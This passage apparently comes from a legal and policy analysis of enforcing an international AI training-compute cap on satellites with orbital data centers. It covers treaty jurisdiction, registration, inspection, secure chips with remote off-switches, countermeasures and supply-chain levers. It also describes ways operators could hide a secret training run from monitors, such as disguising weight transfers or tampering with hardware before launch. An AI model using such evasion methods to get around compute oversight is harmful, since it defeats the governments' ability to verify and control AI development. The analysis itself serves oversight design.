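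If SpaceX sold a Starmind satellite to a company in a state outside the agreement, the satellite would stay on the American register, so the sale alone would not free it from a cap that covers registered satellites. American export rules can also require a licence to transfer a satellite's registration, control or ownership to a foreigner, even though the satellite stays in orbit. The buyer could still control the satellite from a ground station at home, as the Russians did with Rimsat's satellites. American regulators would do better to attach conditions before approving the sale, such as requiring SpaceX to keep the ability to switch off the chips.

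### A company in a non-party buys an American launch

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and Country N has not. N is a party to both the Outer Space Treaty and the Registration Convention. A new company in N buys a launch from Florida for a satellite with 500 H100-equivalents, and N registers the satellite. The company then trains a model on it and passes the limit after 23 days at full speed.

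N is responsible for the company under Article VI, by almost any test of which state is the "appropriate" one, and it has the power to stop the run. But N has not joined the cap, so it is allowed to let the run continue.

The United States is a launching state because the satellite was launched from its territory. Whether it has broken the cap depends on the cap's wording. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids it to permit large runs by entities within its jurisdiction, and the company in N is outside that jurisdiction. The draft's separate controls on moving chips might have caught the satellite earlier. If the cap also barred parties from launching satellites that no party will register or supervise, the United States would be in breach for allowing this launch. China could then complain to the United States about the launch, but it would still have no claim against N over the run.

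| State | Link to the satellite | Answers for | Could it apply the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Home of the company, state of registry | Supervision, and damage as a launching state | Yes, but it has no duty to |
| United States | Place of launch | Damage | Before launch, or later if N has agreed |
| Home state of the company's owners | Control of the company | Possibly the company's activities | Yes, through a law that covers foreign subsidiaries |
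| Home state of a customer | Use of the chips | Disputed | Yes, against the customer |
| China, with no link | None | Nothing | No |

The company's plan is weakest at registration, because N can register the satellite only as a launching state, and it is a launching state only if it procured the launch. If N wants the registration fee without the liability and says the company bought the launch privately, the United States is the only launching state, and the Registration Convention obliges it to register the satellite. American law could then apply on board, and a cap that covers registered satellites would require the United States to stop the run. To keep the satellite off the American register, N has to accept liability for as long as the satellite exists.

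Even if N does accept it, the two launching states have to agree that N will register the satellite. The United States usually leaves registration of a foreign customer's satellite to the customer's government, but no treaty requires it to. It could withhold its agreement, or agree only if it may inspect the satellite's logs and enforce the cap. It should ask for this before liftoff, while N's company still needs the rocket.

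A state can also regulate the company through its owners and customers. Suppose Americans had set it up in N to avoid the cap, much as Rimsat's founders chose Nevis, though for other reasons. Congress could prohibit them from training a model through a foreign subsidiary. It could also forbid American laboratories from renting the satellite. Neither law would apply to a company owned entirely by citizens of N that sold only to customers in non-party states.

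The case changes if N, like dozens of other states, has not joined the Outer Space Treaty either. N would then have no duty under Article VI to supervise its company, and Article VIII would not protect its claim to jurisdiction on board the satellite. Under the space treaties, other governments could turn only to the United States. If responsibility follows the launch, the satellite's activities would be American national activities, though lawyers who look to the operator's nationality would disagree. If N were also outside the Registration Convention, the United States could not rely on N to register the satellite, so its safest course would be to register the satellite itself.

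The American powers would not help if N's company bought its launch from another state outside the cap. Russia, India, Japan and Europe, which launches from French Guiana, can all lift a satellite of Starmind's size. If one of them stayed out, N's company could launch there, and no party to the cap would be linked to the satellite through its launch, registration or operator. Tonga's venture also depended on a second state. Nilson had orbital positions to lease but struggled to pay for satellites to fill them, until Russia, short of cash after the Soviet Union collapsed, offered satellites and launches for less than a third of the Western price.

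## How could a breach in orbit be found and stopped?

A company might secretly exceed a compute cap in a state that has agreed to the cap, or openly exceed it in a state that has not. Other governments would need evidence to stop a secret run and some form of pressure to stop an open one. The space treaties provide little of either, since they give no government the right to look inside another's satellite and set up no court to hear complaints.

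### No right to inspect a satellite

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues depends on inspectors reaching the chips, which they cannot do in orbit. It requires continuous checks at every large cluster, using cameras, power measurements and people on site. If inspectors cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off and prove that they stay off. On a literal reading, a Starmind satellite's computers would have to be off when it entered orbit.

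The draft also provides for surprise visits, called challenge inspections. A government would have 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site, at most 20 times a year. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own companies. If both agreed, inspectors could visit the satellite operator's control room and ground stations instead of the satellite, and might find training code, logs or a copy of the model, but only if the operator had kept them.

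Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit one another's stations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, provided that they give reasonable advance notice and open their own installations in return. This right does not cover satellites in orbit around the Earth.

Two other articles of the Outer Space Treaty allow governments to ask questions. Under Article IX, a state may request consultations if it believes that another state's activity could harmfully interfere with peaceful uses of space, but the other state does not have to open its records or stop the activity. Article XI requires states to tell the UN and the public about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, as far as "feasible and practicable". A government could ask under Article XI what a satellite computes, but the operator's government could reply that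 trade secrets make an answer impracticable. The UN register would not help either, since a state can describe an orbital data center there simply as "computing".

Vishal Sharma writes in JURIST that several regulators, whom he does not name, privately admit that their powers to inspect or seize equipment do not work in orbit. The treaties support the point about inspection.

### What could replace a visit?

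An article in the National Law Review argues that better contracts cannot make up for the lack of physical access. It suggests certifying hardware before launch, checking it remotely afterwards and requiring operators to report incidents.

Certification is the easiest of these, because inspectors can examine a satellite before launch. They could count the chips, record the serial numbers, measure the speed of the laser links and seal the computing module. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a precedent. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it.

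A launch inspection can show how much a satellite could compute, but not what it will compute. Under the strictest cap, 10^24 FLOP, a satellite running at full speed for five years could carry only six H100-equivalents. A Starmind satellite is likely to carry nearly 300, so inspecting it would confirm that it could break the cap. Inspection is more useful for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which no single satellite could reach in its lifetime. Inspectors would mainly need to check that the links between satellites were too slow for hundreds of them to train one model together. The permitted speed would have to be very low, because training methods that exchange data only occasionally can work over ordinary laser links.

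Seals are harder to check in orbit than on the ground. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment, and they work because inspectors come back to check them. A seal on a satellite would have to transmit a signal showing that it was intact. But nobody can open a satellite in orbit to swap its chips or attach a probe, so an operator would have to tamper with the hardware before launch, when inspectors could be watching. This advantage would disappear if operators began docking new computing modules in space, as Starcloud plans.

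The operator could still change the software, so inspectors would need reports from the chips themselves. Each chip could count its operations and sign the total with a secret key built into it, and the same method could certify which program was running. The operator would also declare all the work its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of it on identical chips on the ground to check the declaration. If the declared work accounted for every operation the chips had counted, none would be left for a secret run.

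No chip can yet do this reliably enough. Scher and colleagues think owners could get around remote monitoring that uses today's technology. They adopt an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that developing chips secure enough to stop a government that tried to cheat but feared getting caught would take two to five years. Less secure versions could be ready within months. Scher and colleagues hope the new security can be added to existing chips on the ground in one to two years. In orbit an operator can update only the software, so a satellite launched without secure chips would stay hard to monitor until it retired. States that want to allow large computing satellites under a cap should therefore require secure chips before launch.

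Secure chips could also have a remote off switch. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an authority can cut the power to all the chips in a building at one point. Every satellite has its own power supply, so the switch would have to be on board. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely when it could not verify their use, but the United States could veto an order against an American satellite. The chips could instead need a licence that expired every week unless both countries renewed it, so either country could stop the computing by refusing. This would be difficult to negotiate because each country would be giving a rival power over a large commercial network. A fault in the licensing system could also shut the whole network down.

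Monitoring at ground stations would show how much data a satellite sent and received. A typical training run involves one large upload and one large download, while a satellite that answers users' questions exchanges many small messages. But the traffic is encrypted, and an operator could disguise the pattern by loading the dataset before launch and hiding the finished weights among ordinary traffic. A 100 Gbps link could send a trillion weights in less than three minutes. If the operator ran the model only in orbit, the weights would never need to come down.

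Inspectors of Starmind would also have to monitor Starlink, which will carry the satellites' data. If they watched only Starmind's backup radio antennas, they would see almost nothing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants operators to publish which ground stations they depend on, and that would at least show inspectors where to look.

Governments could also add computing power to the UN register. An entry could list a satellite's chips, their total speed and memory, and the speed of its links. Other governments could check the entry against the inspection before launch and their own observations of the satellite in orbit, though it would not show what the chips were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centers on the ground above about 10 megawatts, and that smaller ones may pass for ordinary buildings. A 120-kilowatt satellite is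 not concealed by a building, and its solar panels and radiators give a rough idea of its power. A false entry would therefore be much easier to prove than a secret training run, so the cap should make false entries a violation in their own right.

None of these checks alone would reliably reveal a secret run. A run in orbit still needs engineers on the ground, though, and one of them might report it. The draft requires parties to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and to offer them and their families asylum.

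Governments would also have to act quickly on a suspected breach. Under the draft, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. That is fast enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would take one Starmind satellite weeks. But further training of an existing model has a lower limit, which it could pass before the explanation was due.

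### What can an injured state claim?

If a state breaks the cap, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the consequences, unless the cap sets its own. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). But courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law.

Under a cap between the United States and China, a breach by one injures the other. Under a cap with many parties, a state counts as injured if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the other parties. For the second condition, the Commission had in mind agreements such as disarmament treaties, where each party holds back only because the others do, and a compute cap is similar. Even parties that do not count as injured may demand that the run stop.

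An injured state may demand that

- the other state end the breach and, where appropriate, promise not to repeat it;
- it restore the earlier situation, which here would mean deleting the weights and every copy;
- it pay for any financial loss;
- it acknowledge the breach or apologize, if the other remedies do not make up for the injury.

Deleting the model's weights is the most important remedy but also the hardest to verify, because a copy fits on a few hard drives. Compensation would do little to deter a company, since a training run that has not yet harmed anybody has caused no loss to pay for.

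If the other state refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that are lawful as a response to a breach. Article 52 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires the injured state to first call on the other state to comply, announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it may act to preserve its rights before giving notice. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and may not involve force. They must end when the other state has complied.

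An injured state may still take countermeasures after a training run ends, because the responsible state must still make reparation. It could continue them until the responsible state deleted the weights. It would have to stop if the run was over and the dispute was before a court that could bind both states.

An injured state would do better to respond by suspending a separate promise, such as a trade concession, than by starting a large training run of its own. It could not undo what it learned from such a run, and the world would then have two dangerous models. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets a party suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but suspending the cap would free both sides to train.

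The International Law Commission (2001) notes in its commentary that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk if the breach turns out not to have happened. Evidence that would convince an intelligence agency might not convince other governments, especially when nobody can examine the satellite.

No court would automatically hear the dispute. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, the People's Republic of China has never given one, and the Outer Space Treaty does not refer disputes to any court. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague has had special rules for space disputes since 2011, but both sides must agree to use them. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the decision to the Executive Council, where a finding against the United States or China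 would need that country's own vote. Both countries also have a veto in the UN Security Council. States drafting a cap could accept a court's jurisdiction in advance, but neither the United States nor China is likely to do so on a matter of national security.

### Disabling another state's satellite

As a last resort, the draft allows a party to take what it calls Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence. The party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions. The other parties promise not to treat an action that meets the draft's conditions as aggression.

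A state outside the agreement has made no such promise. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would develop so fast that states may have to act before an attack. Most lawyers who allow earlier self-defense require the attack to be imminent, and few governments would accept that a training run on a commercial satellite justifies force. A cyberattack that took over the satellite without destroying it would probably still violate the state of registry's rights under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty.

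Destroying a satellite would also create debris, which the Lowy Institute warns could threaten unrelated satellites for years, including those that provide weather forecasts and navigation. When China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites in 2007, at an altitude of about 860 kilometers, the debris included more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Starmind's licence allows orbits up to 1,002 kilometers, where debris can last for centuries. The US Government Accountability Office has warned that crowded orbits could increase the risk of collisions, including with crewed spacecraft, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026).

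Disabling the satellite by cyberattack would avoid an explosion, but if the operator permanently lost control, the satellite, which weighs several tonnes, could no longer avoid collisions with others. The state of registry might also mistake the cyberattack for the first step in a wider attack on its military satellites. The Lowy Institute therefore recommends direct lines between governments and operators, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Neither method would recover model weights that the operator had already copied to the ground.

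### Levers on the ground

Governments can lawfully put pressure on an operator, for example by refusing to sell it chips. If the refusal does not violate a trade agreement or another obligation, the government does not have to prove a breach or offer to negotiate. This is the main advantage over countermeasures, which a government cannot use against a state that has not joined the cap, because that state has broken no obligation. The table compares four lawful forms of pressure with registration.

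| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it can stop | How an operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | States without their own chip industry | Existing stocks, smuggling or Chinese chips |
| Launch | The United States, China and a few others | Operators without a rocket at home | A launch from a state outside the cap |
| Ground stations | Host states and the owners of laser networks | Operators that depend on foreign stations | Stations at home |
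| Market access | Large economies | Companies that sell abroad | Selling or using the model at home |
| Registration | Launching states | Operators whose state of registry has joined the cap | Another launching state's register |

Restricting launches would be an effective way to stop a constellation. Forethought considers Starship the only rocket on course to launch orbital data centers cheaply and in large numbers. It does not expect China's planned equivalent, Long March 9, before 2030 to 2033. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, against at least 150 for Starship. By weight alone, New Glenn would need about 17 to 37 flights to launch the 180 to 400 Starmind-sized satellites that could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Restricting launches would be much less effective for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a single satellite could breach it and several countries could launch one.

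Chips are a better point of control because every operator needs them, whatever the cap, but the controls cannot recall chips that have already been sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Even 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks of 72, though many would be older and slower than those planned for Starmind, and none would be built for space. Without new supplies, an illegal constellation would gradually lose computing power as its chips failed.

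The other measures work mainly against businesses. A government that wanted a powerful model for its own use could build ground stations on its own soil and would not care about foreign customers, so losing its satellites' access to the American radio market would not affect it.

### Can a cap work without every state?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his colleagues work, argues that a cap does not need universal membership. It says a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could prevent dangerous training in countries that stay out. Members would not sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, and would monitor their own data centers to stop anyone renting them for an illegal run. They would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad. Members would get access to the coalition's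 computing power, while non-members could face import bans on their AI services, sanctions and eventually sabotage. MIRI expects non-members' chip stocks to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete.

MIRI also lists ways non-member states could cause problems. Researchers might move there, companies in member states might secretly send their work there, and better algorithms might reduce the number of chips needed. Firms in member states would lobby against rules that their foreign competitors didn't have to follow. A non-member that thought it was close to superintelligence might rush to build it before anyone could intervene.

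MIRI's examples from nuclear arms control are not very reassuring. It points out that North Korea faced crippling sanctions after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that Iran's nuclear program suffered repeated sabotage, but North Korea still built the bomb. Scher and colleagues insist that nobody may develop superintelligence even once, a much stricter standard than the treaty has met.

The argument applies best to a country such as India or Russia, which has rockets but depends on others for advanced chips. If the coalition kept chips away from such a country, the number of satellites it could launch or register would hardly matter. The coalition would have to start before the country had a stock of chips.

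MIRI assumes that the United States and China would both be members. If China stayed out, the coalition would have little to withhold, because China has its own rockets, launch sites, ground stations and register, and a large home market. Its Three-Body constellation is already in orbit, and *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) names the Chinese company Adaspace among those pursuing data centers in space. China is weakest in chips, since it is still trying to build its own supply chain for the most advanced ones. But Scher and colleagues list the CloudMatrix 384, a machine built from Chinese chips, among those over their limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Export controls could make a Chinese run slower and more expensive, but they could not prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP. Chinese companies have already completed larger runs on the ground.

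The cap would fail just as surely if the United States stayed out, and American companies have better chips and cheaper launches. Trump's opposition to international AI rules makes a US refusal the more likely obstacle for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Chip and launch controls would do more than registration to prevent a breach, because they apply before the satellite is in orbit and can affect countries that have refused to join. They lose most of their effect after launch, when the parties need a government with legal power over the satellite. The register usually determines which government that is. The coalition could link chip controls to registration by approving chips for orbital use only if a party to the cap promised to register the satellite and the chips had built-in workload reporting.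 An operator that wanted the best chips would then have to let a country bound by the cap register its satellite.
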